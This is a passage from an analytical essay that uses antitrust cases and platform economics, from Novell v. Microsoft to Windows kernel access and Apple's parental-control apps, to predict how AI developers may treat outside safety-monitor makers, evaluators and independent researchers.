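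In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court made clear that the exception was narrow, describing *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of what the law forbids. A statute had forced Verizon, a telephone company, to share its network with competitors. Because Verizon had never chosen to share, its reluctance to do so did not show that it was giving up profitable business to hurt them, and the court ruled in its favor.

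From these cases Gorsuch took two conditions that Novell had to meet:

1. Microsoft and Novell already had a voluntary and presumably profitable relationship.
2. Microsoft gave up short-term profits by ending it, and its decision would have been irrational except as a way to harm competition.

Novell met the first condition, because Microsoft had chosen to share the interfaces and had benefited when other companies wrote programs for Windows. Gorsuch acknowledged that this condition may make a monopolist hesitate to cooperate with a rival at all, for fear that it can never stop. An AI developer that had never given outsiders access to its model would be safer from such a claim than one that gave access and later withdrew it.

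Novell failed the second condition, the profit-sacrifice test, because it had no evidence that Microsoft expected to lose money overall. Microsoft's share of the operating system market went from about 90% before Windows 95 to at least 95% afterwards. Gates's email, Novell's best evidence of motive, weakened Novell's case on this point, because a company that wants to give its own product "a real advantage" is trying to make more money. Gorsuch added that if hostile emails were enough to prove a violation, the law would punish only companies that were careless about what they wrote.

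### The profit-sacrifice test in numbers

Suppose a company sells a platform for $50 and an office suite for $40, and neither costs anything to make. The company withdraws an interface that a rival suite was going to use. As a result, two people decide not to buy the platform, and twenty people buy the company's suite instead of the rival's.

- Lost platform sales: 2 × $50 = $100
- Extra suite sales: 20 × $40 = $800
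- Net gain: $800 − $100 = $700

The company makes more money immediately, so it has sacrificed nothing and the refusal is lawful. It would still make more money if only three people switched to its suite.

The answer would change if a court looked only at the platform, where the company lost $100. Novell never asked the Tenth Circuit to separate the two businesses, but Gorsuch explained why he would have refused. Microsoft was one company trying to maximize its total profit. If courts judged each product separately, a large company might have to give up an overall gain to support a less efficient rival that sold only one of them.

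If the company sold no suite, the same refusal would cost it $100 and earn it nothing, so a court would have more reason to ask why it refused. The test therefore best protects a company that sells a competing product, which is also the company with the most to gain from shutting a rival out. An AI developer with its own safety monitor could defend cutting off a rival monitor more easily than a developer without one.

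The test would help an evaluator such as METR even less, because the rule in *Aspen Skiing* concerns refusals to deal with rivals, and METR does not compete with AI developers.

### Can a profitable refusal still harm competition?

The American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that argues for competition and consumer protection, asked the full Tenth Circuit to rehear the case. Its general counsel argued in Brunell (2013), *Brief for Amicus Curiae American Antitrust Institute*, that Gorsuch had turned one kind of evidence, the sacrifice of profit, into a requirement. A company that gives up profit for no good reason probably means to harm competition, but a company can also harm competition while making money from the first day. Brunell thought this had probably happened even in *Aspen Skiing*, where the larger company's market share rose in the first year. Two of the Institute's advisers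 worked at law firms representing Novell and a third had been one of Novell's experts, though none of them helped write the brief.

Brunell's main objection was that profit is not the same as efficiency. In the example above, the company earned its extra $800 from twenty people who bought its suite because the one they preferred was late. The company hadn't made its suite better or cheaper. If a court leaves out that $800, the refusal costs the company $100 and makes no sense except as a way to hold back a rival. The result depends on whether the court counts money earned by excluding a rival as an ordinary business gain, which is the question the test was supposed to help it answer.

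Brunell offered two counterexamples to Gorsuch's test. In the first, a monopolist burns down a rival's factory and earns more from a second product that the rival also made there. Those earnings would not excuse the arson, but arson is an attack on someone else's property, and Gorsuch applied his test only to refusals to deal. The second example is harder to answer. If Microsoft had withheld every Windows interface from Novell, WordPerfect would hardly have worked on Windows at all. By Gorsuch's reasoning, that would also have been lawful as long as Office gained more than Windows lost.

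Brunell also thought the fear of central planning was misplaced here, because Novell wanted only damages and Microsoft had already set the terms of sharing when it gave out the interfaces. He added that access matters more in markets such as software, where rivals can't compete effectively unless their products work with the dominant platform.

Brunell has the better argument on the economics, but Gorsuch's rule is easier to apply, because a court would struggle to work out which of the twenty buyers really preferred the late product. Gorsuch accepted that the rule might permit some harmful refusals, which he thought better than discouraging competition by forcing companies to share.

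Gorsuch's ruling stood because the Supreme Court declined to hear Novell's appeal in April 2014, without giving a reason (Mackie 2014, *Supreme Court Denies Novell Its Last Appeal in Microsoft Antitrust Suit*). That ended the case, but it doesn't mean the Supreme Court agreed with all of his reasoning. European law is less forgiving of companies that refuse to help rivals. According to National Law Review's *Applying Aspen Skiing, Tenth Circuit Finds Microsoft Not Liable*, the European Commission asks whether a rival needs the product to compete and whether the refusal is likely to eliminate competition and harm consumers.

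### What Microsoft had lost in 2001

In 2001, twelve years before Gorsuch's ruling, Microsoft lost much of a bigger case, brought by the government. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The main threats to that monopoly were Netscape's web browser, Navigator, and Java, a programming system made by Sun Microsystems. Both could have served as middleware, so the government's theory resembled the one Novell used later. The table compares some of the conduct in that case with the 1994 withdrawal.

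| What Microsoft did | Illegal? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Barred computer makers from removing the icons for its browser, Internet Explorer | Yes | It discouraged them from installing a rival browser |
| Made exclusive deals with internet providers | Yes | The deals kept Navigator from most of the providers' customers |
| Gave software companies early technical information if they made Internet Explorer their default | Yes | The condition shut out rival browsers |
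| Pressed the chipmaker Intel to stop helping Sun with Java | Yes | It had no justification that helped competition |
| Misled developers about its Java tools | Yes | They unknowingly wrote programs that ran only on Windows |
| Built a version of Java that was incompatible with Sun's | No | It ran programs faster on Windows |
| Withdrew the namespace extensions | No (2013) | Microsoft did not sacrifice profit |

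In most of the cases where Microsoft broke the law, it interfered in dealings between other companies. Gorsuch likewise wrote that a monopolist is more likely to break the law by "failing to leave its rivals alone" than by failing to help them.

The deals with software companies are the closest comparison with the namespace extensions, because they also involved technical information about Windows. Under Gorsuch's rule, Microsoft could probably have kept that information to itself. It broke the law by offering the information to companies in return for their favouring its browser. Similarly, an AI developer with a monopoly would take a bigger legal risk by giving early model access only to tool makers that agreed not to support a competitor's model than by giving it to nobody.

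Novell itself had once alleged that Microsoft's agreements with computer makers kept WordPerfect off new machines. But it dropped its separate claim about exclusionary agreements before the trial, which then focused on the withdrawn interfaces.

The government also had less to prove about cause and effect. It only had to show that shutting out young competitors like Navigator and Java could reasonably have helped Microsoft keep its Windows monopoly, not that they would have broken it. Novell wanted damages, so it also had to connect the withdrawal to its own losses.

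Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems in both cases, and it did not dispute this when Novell sued. Several AI developers sell comparable models, so anyone who sued one of them for illegally maintaining a monopoly would first have to prove that the developer had one.

### Lies and broken promises

Java was supposed to let developers write a program once and run it on many operating systems. Microsoft publicly promised to cooperate with Sun and supplied tools for writing Java programs. But the tools included commands that worked properly only with Microsoft's version of Java. A Microsoft employee denied to a reporter that the company was splitting the standard, then wrote internally that people would use the tools "without ever realizing" that their programs would run only on Windows.

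Novell also accused Microsoft of deception, because Microsoft had given technical reasons for a decision that Gates made for competitive reasons. Gorsuch replied that the truth would not have helped Novell, because even if Microsoft had announced that it wanted to hold WordPerfect back, Novell would still have lost the interfaces and PerfectOffice would still have been late. The Java developers, by contrast, could have chosen other tools if Microsoft had told them the truth.

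The two judges in Novell's case disagreed about when deception can break antitrust law. Motz thought misleading a competitor could break it if doing so harmed competition. Gorsuch described a narrower category, in which the deception is usually aimed at third parties and is widespread, long-lasting and almost impossible to refute.

Novell also argued that Microsoft had encouraged it to build on the interfaces before taking them away. An earlier Tenth Circuit ruling, about a ski resort, had left open a possible claim against a company for "first inviting an investment and then disallowing the use of the investment". Gorsuch gave that remark little weight and held that a claim of this kind still has to meet the profit-sacrifice test.

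US antitrust law would therefore do little to enforce a public promise of access to an AI model. A developer that sincerely promised to let outsiders test its models and later changed its mind would be in much the same position as Microsoft in October 1994. If it secretly gave evaluators a weaker model than the one it sold, it would look more like Microsoft in the Java case, because the lie itself would spoil their work. Even then, a court would ask whether the developer had a monopoly and whether the lie had harmed competition, and a misleading safety test might not harm rivals or the market in a way that antitrust law recognises.

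A tool maker that built its product around the promise would have a better case, but it would need evidence that the developer was lying when it made the promise. Novell came closer to having such evidence than most companies could, because the Hood Canal plan predated Microsoft's offer to share the interfaces. But Gates's emails from the autumn of 1994 fit a change of mind better than a deliberate deception.

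## When does a platform owner gain by shutting outsiders out?

In the worked example of the profit-sacrifice test, a company made $700 by withdrawing an interface from a rival office suite. The example assumes that the platform's price is $50 either way, which is doubtful. A good rival suite makes the platform worth more to people who want that suite, so the company could have left the interface alone and charged more for the platform.

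### The Chicago argument

Economists at the University of Chicago turned this point into a general argument that platform owners seldom gain by taking over the markets for complements. Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, traces the argument to Aaron Director's teaching and quotes an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a calculation that needs one second of computer time and ten punch cards, which anyone can buy for 1 cent each. The only company that rents out computers can charge 90 cents for the second and let the customer buy the cards elsewhere. If it instead makes the customer buy cards from it at 10 cents each, the ten cards use up the whole dollar and the company has to give the computer time away. After paying 10 cents for the cards, it keeps the same 90 cents.

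A platform owner loses money by excluding outsiders who make better complements. Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, describe a games console worth $100 to each player when many studios compete to write games for it, and $70 when the console's owner has taken over the games market. The takeover forces the owner to cut the console's price by $30. If the owner makes $20 per player from its games monopoly, it loses $10 per player overall. If it makes $40, it gains $10, but Farrell and Weiser argue that the takeover has then probably increased the total value of consoles and games.

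On this view, a platform owner looks after the makers of complements because it profits from their work, but it may still have good reasons to make some complements itself. Sega, for example, developed the leading games for its Genesis console in-house, presumably to control what it offered players.

An AI developer should therefore welcome an outside monitor that makes its coding agent safer, since customers will pay more for a safer agent. But the developer can charge customers only for what the monitor is worth to them. Suppose a monitor is worth $10 to each customer and also prevents $50 of harm to other people. A developer that shuts it out gives up $10 per customer. If it earns $15 per customer from a less effective monitor of its own, it is $5 better off, while other people lose much of their protection. The Chicago argument is weaker for safety tools than for word processors, because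 a word processor mostly benefits its buyer.

### Where the argument fails

Posner's example assumes that anyone can make punch cards at the same low cost, so nobody can drive card makers out for good. Whinston dropped that assumption. Suppose a software company spends $1 million a year on programmers and earns $100 from each of 15,000 customers, or $1.5 million. The platform owner then bundles a similar program with its platform, and 6,000 customers stop paying for the outside one. The software company now earns $900,000, which is less than it spends on programmers, so it closes. The platform owner can then raise its prices. Bundling works best as a way to drive out rivals when the owner can't easily undo it, for instance because it has built one product into the other or made its interfaces incompatible with rivals' products.

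Whinston also found that the Chicago argument holds if people need the platform for every use of the complement. The owner can then always profit from competition among complement makers by charging more for the platform. The argument fails if some people use the complement without the platform. Farrell and Weiser give the example of a beach resort with one hotel and an independent restaurant. If the hotel bundles meals with its rooms, the restaurant may lose so much business that it closes, and the hotel can raise the price of meals. Overnight guests will pay less for their rooms as a result, but day-trippers don't rent rooms, so the hotel keeps whatever extra they pay for meals.

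WordPerfect had customers who didn't use Windows, because versions of it ran on other operating systems. Similarly, a safety monitor that works with several developers' agents has customers who don't use a given developer's agents.

The maker of a complement can also become a rival. Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, show how a monopolist can use bundling to protect its monopoly in later years and extend it into an emerging market. An outsider with a successful complement has customers, and income that could help pay for a platform of its own. If bundling denies it both, it may never try to build one. American film studios, for example, supplied programmes to the television networks while federal rules kept them out of the network business. After a court struck the rules down, they launched three networks.

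Novell made a version of this argument about PerfectOffice, and it failed in court partly because PerfectOffice had so few users. A company that makes safety monitors is unlikely to train a frontier model. But a monitor that works the same way with every agent helps customers change agents, so a developer might dislike it.

The Chicago argument also holds only if the owner can raise the platform's price. When regulators capped the price of AT&T's local telephone service, the company could not collect its profit there, so it had a reason to favour its own telephones and long-distance service. Free products have the opposite limit, because a company can't cut a price below zero to win users. *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Nonnegative Price Constraints* shows that the Chicago argument fails in this case too, and that bundling can get the owner around the limit. This matters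 for safety filters and monitors, which a developer may well supply at no extra charge.

Farrell and Weiser give a numerical example of the concern, which Gorsuch shared, that a monopolist may refuse to cooperate for fear that it can never stop. Their platform owner can make $10 per customer by keeping complements to itself. If it opened the platform, customers would pay either $6 or $12 more for it, and the owner thinks the two equally likely. Its best plan is to open the platform, learn which amount customers will pay, and close it again if the amount is $6. Leaving aside the trial period, that plan is worth $11 per customer on average. If the law might stop it from closing again, opening is worth only $9 on average, less than the $10 it can make by staying closed, so the owner never opens the platform.

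An owner may also refuse a harmless request because it fears a precedent. AT&T objected to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fit over a telephone's mouthpiece for privacy. Farrell and Weiser can't see why the cup itself would have troubled AT&T, but accepting it might have encouraged regulators to allow other attachments. An AI developer could similarly refuse one evaluator a minor privilege because it expects regulators to demand the same for everyone.

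Some owners misjudge their own interests. Farrell and Weiser, who had both worked on competition policy for the US government, write that in their experience business people are often reluctant to help outsiders compete with an in-house product, even when doing so would be profitable.

### Adding the rival's product to the bundle

In 1998 RealNetworks had more than 90% of the market for software that plays audio and video over the internet. Microsoft included its own player in Windows at no extra charge, and the matching server software in the version of Windows it sold to businesses. Microsoft's player offered no major improvement over Real's, but Real rapidly lost share. *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2007) calls this strategy envelopment, in which the owner of one platform enters another's market by bundling the two products.

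Envelopment makes it hard for the target to defend itself by cutting prices. If Microsoft had sold its player separately, Real could have matched the price. But anyone who wanted Windows got Microsoft's player with it, so Real had to persuade people to get a second one. Real was also losing the users who had made its format attractive to broadcasters. Eisenmann and colleagues expect envelopment of complements to work best when the two products have largely the same users.

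This strategy rarely destroys the target. Eisenmann and colleagues gathered 42 examples and, in a 2010 revision of their paper, classified the outcomes. The attacker largely or fully displaced the target in 4 cases, entered the market without dislodging the target in 30, and failed or was doing badly in 8. They collected the cases to develop their theory, not as a representative sample, and some targets that survived until 2010 have since declined. Still, the cases people remember, such as Netscape and Real, are unusual even on a list compiled to illustrate the strategy.

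### What happened when Amazon and Google entered

Amazon runs a marketplace for outside sellers and can start selling any of their products itself. In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) recorded 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It tended to choose products with high sales and good reviews, and to avoid those whose sellers had to answer many customer questions. Zhu and Liu compared the products Amazon began selling with similar ones it had left alone, and found that Amazon's entry increased demand and cut shipping costs for customers but discouraged the affected sellers from expanding on the site.

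Crawford, Courthoud and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace*, using a record of every sale in the home and kitchen department of Amazon's German marketplace from July 2016 to May 2021. When Amazon began to sell a product that a single outside merchant had introduced, they found no effect on outside sellers' total revenue over the next 40 weeks. Amazon's own sales were typically 3% to 7% of what outsiders had been selling before. In 40% of cases, Amazon stopped selling the product within those 40 weeks.

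Amazon supplied the data for this second study and paid the researchers for their time, though they write that the company had no role in the analysis. They also left out cases where Amazon entered early in a product's life, because a surge in demand might explain both the entry and the later sales. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Crawford and colleagues also found that Amazon preferred fast-growing products with little competition. Amazon seemed to be filling gaps in the market only when the researchers compared it with the largest outside merchants.

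Evidence from Google's Android is mixed as well. *Threat of platform‐owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) found that app makers who faced a greater threat of competition from Google shifted effort from the affected apps to other work and raised those apps' prices. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* followed 6,620 apps around the 2015 launch of Google Photos and found that outside makers of photography apps innovated more after the launch.

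In these studies the platform owner competed with outsiders but did not cut off their access. Amazon also collects a fee on outsiders' sales, so it loses that revenue if they leave. The studies suggest that platform owners often enter successful markets for complementary products and that the outsiders often survive, but they provide little evidence about what happens when an owner withdraws an interface.

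Intel has tended to avoid competing with companies that build devices for its chips. Zhu and Liu suggest this is because those companies must spend heavily on work that is useful only with Intel's products, and would stop if they expected Intel to take their market. Building an AI safety monitor probably takes much less work specific to one developer, so AI developers have less reason to avoid competing with the companies that build them.

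### Safety tool makers as rivals

The conditions for exclusion fit safety tool makers fairly well. Writing a monitor costs a lot and copying it costs almost nothing, so a company that loses customers can quickly have too few to cover its costs. Some monitors work with several developers' agents. A developer that has its own monitor, as OpenAI does with Codex auto-review, can build it into the agent.

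Everyone who buys a monitor for a particular agent uses that agent, but most of the agent's users may never have thought of buying a monitor. Eisenmann and colleagues would therefore expect the developer to struggle to charge much more for a bundle of the two, so bundling would be profitable only if the developer could add the monitor cheaply. With software it usually can, so it would probably include the monitor at little or no extra charge.

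Two things might protect the outside monitor. Customers can move to another developer's agent, so a developer that blocks a popular monitor may lose agent sales. Some customers will also prefer a monitor from a company that didn't make the agent, for the same reason that a bank doesn't let its traders audit their own accounts. Neither helps much if customers can't tell a good monitor from a poor one.

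### What an evaluator costs a developer

None of the theories about driving out rivals applies directly to an evaluator such as METR. The developer's concern is what the evaluator may publish, and a favourable report is useful only if the evaluator could have published a bad one.

An invented example shows how a developer might weigh the benefit of a good report against the risk of a bad one. Suppose that credibility from an outside evaluation is worth 10, that giving access costs 2 in staff time and risk to trade secrets, and that there is a 20% chance of a finding that costs the developer 60. The value of access is the credibility, minus the cost of access, minus the chance of a bad finding times the loss it causes:

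- Open access: 10 − 2 − (0.2 × 60) = −4
- Access with control over publication: 7 − 2 − (0.2 × 20) = +1
- Refusal: 0

Control might mean a veto, a right to edit or a long delay. It reduces the credibility to 7, because readers trust the report less, and the loss to 20, because the developer can soften or postpone bad news, though some of it may still get out. On these numbers, the developer does best by letting the evaluator in and keeping control over what it publishes. Microsoft had no such compromise with WordPerfect, because a competing product does the same damage to Word's sales however its maker describes it.

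The developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks a bad finding is. With the other numbers unchanged, it prefers open access if it puts the chance below 7.5%, control between 7.5% and 25%, and refusal above 25%. A developer with serious doubts about its model would therefore give outsiders the least access when they most need it.

The example leaves out the benefit of an evaluator finding a flaw that the developer can fix before it causes an accident. If that benefit is worth 5 on average, open access is worth +1 and controlled access +6. Refusing access now looks like the worst choice, but controlled access is still better than open access because the developer learns about the flaw either way. The prediction that developers will set conditions on access is therefore more reliable than any prediction about whether they will refuse it.

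Only some kinds of outside pressure change the result. The table returns to the original numbers and changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Refusal | Controlled access | Open access | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 0 | +1 | −4 | Controlled |
| The law imposes a penalty of 6 for refusal | −6 | +1 | −4 | Controlled |
| The law imposes the same penalty for refusal or control | −6 | −5 | −4 | Open |
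| Customers value uncontrolled findings by 6 more | 0 | +1 | +2 | Open |
| A rival developer gives open access | −7 | −6 | −4 | Open |

A legal duty to give access changes nothing here, because the developer would give access anyway. To change the outcome, the duty must also cover publication, and the penalty must be more than 5. A rule that calls only for "appropriate" access, as the EU code does, may leave the developer's control intact.

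Customer demand gives the developer a reason to open access only if customers can tell a report the developer controls from an independent one. If they valued both kinds of report 6 more, controlled access would be worth +7 to the developer and open access +2, so the developer would keep its control.

In the last row, a rival gives open access, which makes developers that don't look as if they have something to hide. Refusal costs the developer 7 in lost sales, and a controlled report no longer adds any credibility. Open access still loses money, but less than the alternatives. But some developer has to give open access first, and on these numbers it would be one that thought a bad finding very unlikely. Its example would then put pressure on developers that thought a bad finding more likely.

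### Uninvited researchers

A developer can't offer uninvited researchers access in return for control over their work, because they already have access and can publish whatever they find. The developer usually learns what they were doing only when they publish. Closing their accounts then draws attention to the finding, though it may discourage other researchers.

These researchers are also useful because they find flaws for free. A developer would like them to report those flaws privately and would like to keep the power to ban people who misuse the model. If it offers a binding safe harbour, it gives up some of that power in advance. Like the owner in Farrell and Weiser's example that never opens its platform, a developer may prefer to make no promise and tolerate most researchers if it isn't sure how many would abuse a promise and couldn't easily withdraw it.

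### Predictions for the three groups

If competition drives the treatment of safety tool makers, developers will keep selling them ordinary API access but will bundle their own monitors and give those monitors better or earlier information about the model. Developers will most tightly restrict tools that compete with their own or make it easier to switch to another developer. The prediction fails if outside monitors get the same interfaces at the same time as the developer's own, or if developers restrict non-competing tools just as tightly.

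Developers will usually give independent evaluators access but keep some say over what they publish, with the tightest terms for the models that worry developers most. It would count against this prediction if developers widely refused access, or if free publication became normal without pressure from law, customers or a more open rival.

Developers can be expected to generally tolerate uninvited researchers and invite them to report flaws privately, but make them few binding promises. They should be most likely to close the accounts of researchers whose published findings embarrass them. The first prediction would be wrong if several developers had voluntarily adopted binding safe harbours. The second would be wrong if account closures depended on how dangerous the testing looked and not on what the researcher published.

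## How have other platform owners treated outside security and safety tools?

Microsoft's treatment of WordPerfect is only one case, and WordPerfect was an office program. Some later disputes involved outsiders more like AI evaluators and safety tool makers, because they sold security software, helped parents supervise their children or studied harm on the platform.

### Windows Vista and the locked kernel

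The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the computer's memory, files and devices, and other programs have to go through it to use them. In the early 2000s Symantec and McAfee, the largest security software companies, sold products that altered the Windows kernel while it ran. Seltzer (2006), in *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat*, describes the technique, which works roughly like this:

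1. The kernel keeps a table of the services it offers, such as opening a file, with the location of the code for each one.
2. The security product replaces an entry in the table with the location of its own code.
3. When any program asks for that service, the security product's code runs first and can block the request.

Malicious programs also altered the running kernel, to hide from the computer's owner. To stop anyone from doing this, Microsoft added PatchGuard to the 64-bit versions of Windows XP and Windows Server in 2005. It kept PatchGuard in the 64-bit version of Windows Vista, which went on sale to the public in January 2007. A Microsoft spokesman said in CRN's *Microsoft Stands Firm On PatchGuard* that the company had never intended Windows to run with a modified kernel, and that doing so caused crashes and slowed computers down. Microsoft exempted the 32-bit version so that older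 products would still work.

By then Microsoft was also selling a security service, OneCare. Symantec and McAfee argued that PatchGuard was a roadblock for companies that OneCare would compete with, according to iTnews' *Sophos, eEye in favor of Microsoft's PatchGuard*. Microsoft replied that OneCare had no more freedom to alter the kernel than any other product. That was fair, but OneCare didn't need that freedom. Analysts told IT World Canada that Microsoft's security products had no host intrusion prevention, which watches running programs for suspicious behaviour. Symantec and McAfee used the kernel for this feature. The rule applied to everyone but took nothing away from Microsoft's own products. Similarly, in 1994 Office did not use the interfaces that Microsoft withdrew.

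Some of Symantec and McAfee's competitors sided with Microsoft. Sophos had built its intrusion prevention to examine a program's code before the program ran, which required no changes to the kernel. Its chief technology officer suggested in CRN's *Sophos Takes Microsoft's Side In Vista PatchGuard Spat* that Symantec and McAfee were struggling because they hadn't written their products with 64-bit Vista in mind. Sophos stood to gain from its larger rivals' trouble, but its product was evidence that a security company could work within PatchGuard's limits. Sophos still wanted to help design any new interfaces.

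The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law and had fined Microsoft heavily in 2004, took up the complaints. In September 2006 it advised Microsoft to change Vista's security features, and on October 13 Microsoft agreed. Microsoft's *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript* (2006) describes the compromise. PatchGuard would stay, but Microsoft would create new, documented kernel interfaces for security companies. It would also stop Vista's Security Center from duplicating warnings that a rival's product was already giving. After Symantec complained, Microsoft added a link to other companies' security products beside the link to its own. These changes applied worldwide.

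Within days of Microsoft's promise to provide the interfaces, McAfee complained that it had received nothing about PatchGuard and that waiting for a service pack, a large update after Vista's launch, was "not at all acceptable" (Johnston, 2006, *McAfee Claims Foul on Vista Security Code*). The interfaces arrived with Service Pack 1, which Virus Bulletin expected in mid-March 2008, 17 months after Microsoft's promise and 14 months after Vista went on sale (*Vista SP1 clashing with AV products*, 2008). McAfee had seen early versions by then, and its chief of research told eWeek that the company was "totally pleased" with the direction and that he expected its intrusion prevention to work on 64-bit Vista again (*McAfee Lauds Microsoft's Vista SP1 Security Overhaul*, 2007).

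Microsoft had a credible security reason for PatchGuard. It was in Windows before OneCare went on sale, and it blocked a method of modifying the Windows kernel that malware had used. But that reason does not explain why Microsoft blocked the method about three years before it provided a supported alternative. Without the Commission's attention, Symantec and McAfee might have waited longer.

### Windows after the CrowdStrike outage

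PatchGuard stopped security companies from altering the kernel, but they could still load their own code into it. CrowdStrike did this with Falcon, which protects the computers of many large organizations. An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out an improperly tested update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines (Warren, 2024, *Microsoft's new Windows Resiliency Initiative aims to avoid another CrowdStrike incident*). Microsoft's engineers had warned of a similar but smaller danger in 1994, when they said a bug in another company's namespace extension could bring down Windows.

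Microsoft therefore had a strong reason to remove outsiders from the kernel. It also had a commercial motive, because its own product, Defender, competes with Falcon. But according to a Verge report copied by techyes, partners and regulators had pressed Microsoft not to make such a change alone.

Microsoft chose to consult security companies. It met them in September 2024, and several set out their positions in Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). The Slovak company ESET supported changes provided they did not weaken security or affect performance. Microsoft then designed a set of interfaces, the Windows endpoint security platform, to let security products do more of their work outside the kernel. In a June 2025 statement for Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), CrowdStrike credited the collaboration with "substantial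 improvements" to the plans. Companies that depend on Microsoft are likely to be polite on its blog, so these statements are weak evidence that they were satisfied, but better evidence that Microsoft had shown them its plans in advance.

David Weston, who ran Windows security, gave a commercial reason for this in an interview for CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. "Yes, we compete with the vendors," he said, but making them successful was "in our best interest overall". This is the Chicago argument, applied here to Windows, that good outside security products make the platform worth more.

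The platform became generally available for Windows 11 on November 17, 2026, 28 months after the outage, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026). *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that products began leaving the kernel within a week. *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus* (Maldonado, 2026) lists Defender alongside ESET and Falcon among the products with dates for the change. If Microsoft holds Defender to the same limits as its rivals, it will be harder to accuse Microsoft of using the outage as a pretext for restricting them.

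The Spanish headline describes the kernel as closed to antivirus products, which goes further than Microsoft's description of the platform as a way to reduce "reliance on kernel-mode components". The platform was optional when Microsoft first let companies try it. A harder test of how Microsoft treats outside security companies will come if it makes the platform compulsory and one of them finds it can't do its job from outside the kernel.

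About 100 companies belong to Microsoft's programme for antivirus makers, but only a dozen or so worked closely on the kernel changes, according to Channel Dive. Those few held most of the market. A small company with an unusual product could still find that the new interfaces don't cover what it needs. Even so, Microsoft's case is the best example here of a platform owner with a rival product providing a new form of access before removing the old one.

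### Apple and parental-control apps

In 2018 Apple added Screen Time to the iPhone, a free feature that lets people limit their own or their children's use of the phone. Apple then began removing outside apps that did similar things. By April 2019 it had removed or demanded limits on at least 11 of the 17 most popular ones, according to Engadget's *Apple accused of clamping down on apps competing with Screen Time*.

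Many of these apps relied on mobile device management (MDM), a technology that companies use to control their employees' phones. Parents could use it to block apps on a child's phone remotely. In *The facts about parental control apps* (2019), Apple said its objection was about security, not competition. It said MDM could also give an app maker access to a user's location, email accounts and browsing history, and that hackers could exploit it. Apple said it had given developers 30 days to change their apps.

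The danger was real, and Apple said it had started looking into these uses of MDM in early 2017, before Screen Time existed. Two apps that it named as alternatives, one of them from Verizon, stayed in the App Store. But the House Judiciary Committee (2022), in a report by its Democratic majority's staff, found several reasons to doubt Apple's explanation:

- Apps using MDM had been in the App Store for years, and Apple had approved hundreds of updates to them.
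- Developers complained that some other apps using MDM remained in the store.
- One developer had spent more than $200,000 on an app and another $30,000 on fixing the problem that Apple identified. Apple then told it that it would no longer support parental-control apps at all.

The committee also obtained internal emails. Apple's head of marketing communications wrote, "This is quite incriminating. Is it true?", but he was reacting to the *New York Times* report on the removals, not confessing. Apple's communications staff asked Tim Cook, the chief executive, to approve a "narrative" that the removals were about children's privacy and not competition. A company with an honest explanation would also prepare a statement, so the request doesn't prove that the reason was false. None of these emails is as damaging as Gates's. The approved updates are better evidence, because they suggest that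 Apple tolerated the privacy risk until it had its own product.

Publicity sometimes worked quickly. On October 22, 2018, Nick Kuh wrote about the shutdown of his app, Mute, and five days later he published a post titled "Apple Called". Apple let some apps of this kind stay. Opposition grew in 2019. The app makers Kidslox and Qustodio complained to the European Commission in April, and the Russian security company Kaspersky complained to Russia's competition regulator. MacRumors' *Parental Control App Developers Urge Apple to 'Put Kids First'* (2019) describes a joint campaign by seventeen developers for an interface to Screen Time, supported by Tony Fadell, a former Apple executive.

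On June 3, 2019, Apple changed its rules to let parental-control apps use MDM again if they promised not to sell, use or disclose the data. News broke the same day that federal officials were increasing their antitrust scrutiny of Apple, and MacDailyNews' *Apple backs off crackdown on parental-control apps* (2019) quotes a *New York Times* report that connects the two. A large company is unlikely to rewrite a policy within hours of a news story, although Apple may have already known that an investigation was coming. Apple's annual developer conference also opened that day, and Fadell had urged the campaigners to get their message out before it. The timing alone can't show which pressure mattered most.

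The new rule weakens Apple's original explanation. Apple could have asked developers for a promise about data before removing their apps, and one developer told Apple that "really nothing much" had changed in the technology. *Apple Reverses Course on MDM and Parental Control Apps* (Tsai, 2019) reports that OurPact, one of the best-known apps, had returned by mid-July.

Kaspersky's complaint took longer: Russia's regulator, FAS, ruled against Apple in August 2020 and fined it 906 million roubles, about $12 million, in April 2021. Apple appealed and lost (FAS Russia, *APPEAL UPHELD 906 MILLION RUB FINE IMPOSED BY FAS AGAINST APPLE*). A Russian agency's ruling in favour of a Russian company deserves some caution, but the agency's reasoning was close to the American committee's.

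Apple offered outside developers an interface to Screen Time with iOS 15 in 2021, three years after it launched the feature. MacRumors' *Apple Makes Screen Time API Available to Third-Party Developers* (2021) notes that they had none before. The interface is designed to protect children's privacy. A parent must approve the outside app, which then receives coded tokens instead of the names of the apps and websites the child uses. The app can therefore block a game without its developer learning which game it is. Apple says this guarantees that nobody outside the family can see what a child is doing. Apple evidently could protect children's privacy while admitting competitors, but it gave its own product a three-year head start.

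The interface has also been unreliable. In *Screen Time APIs showing severe inconsistencies* (2026), a post on Apple's forum, a developer complained that time limits often failed to trigger and that Apple had left faults reported in June 2025 unfixed for ten months. The same fault affected Apple's own Screen Time limits, so neglect is a likelier explanation than sabotage, though the effect on an outside company whose product has stopped working is much the same.

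### Researchers with nothing to sell

Laura Edelson and her colleagues at New York University ran Ad Observatory, a project that did not compete with Facebook's products. It asked volunteers to install a browser extension that collected the political ads they saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook's public ad library did not show in detail how advertisers chose their audiences.

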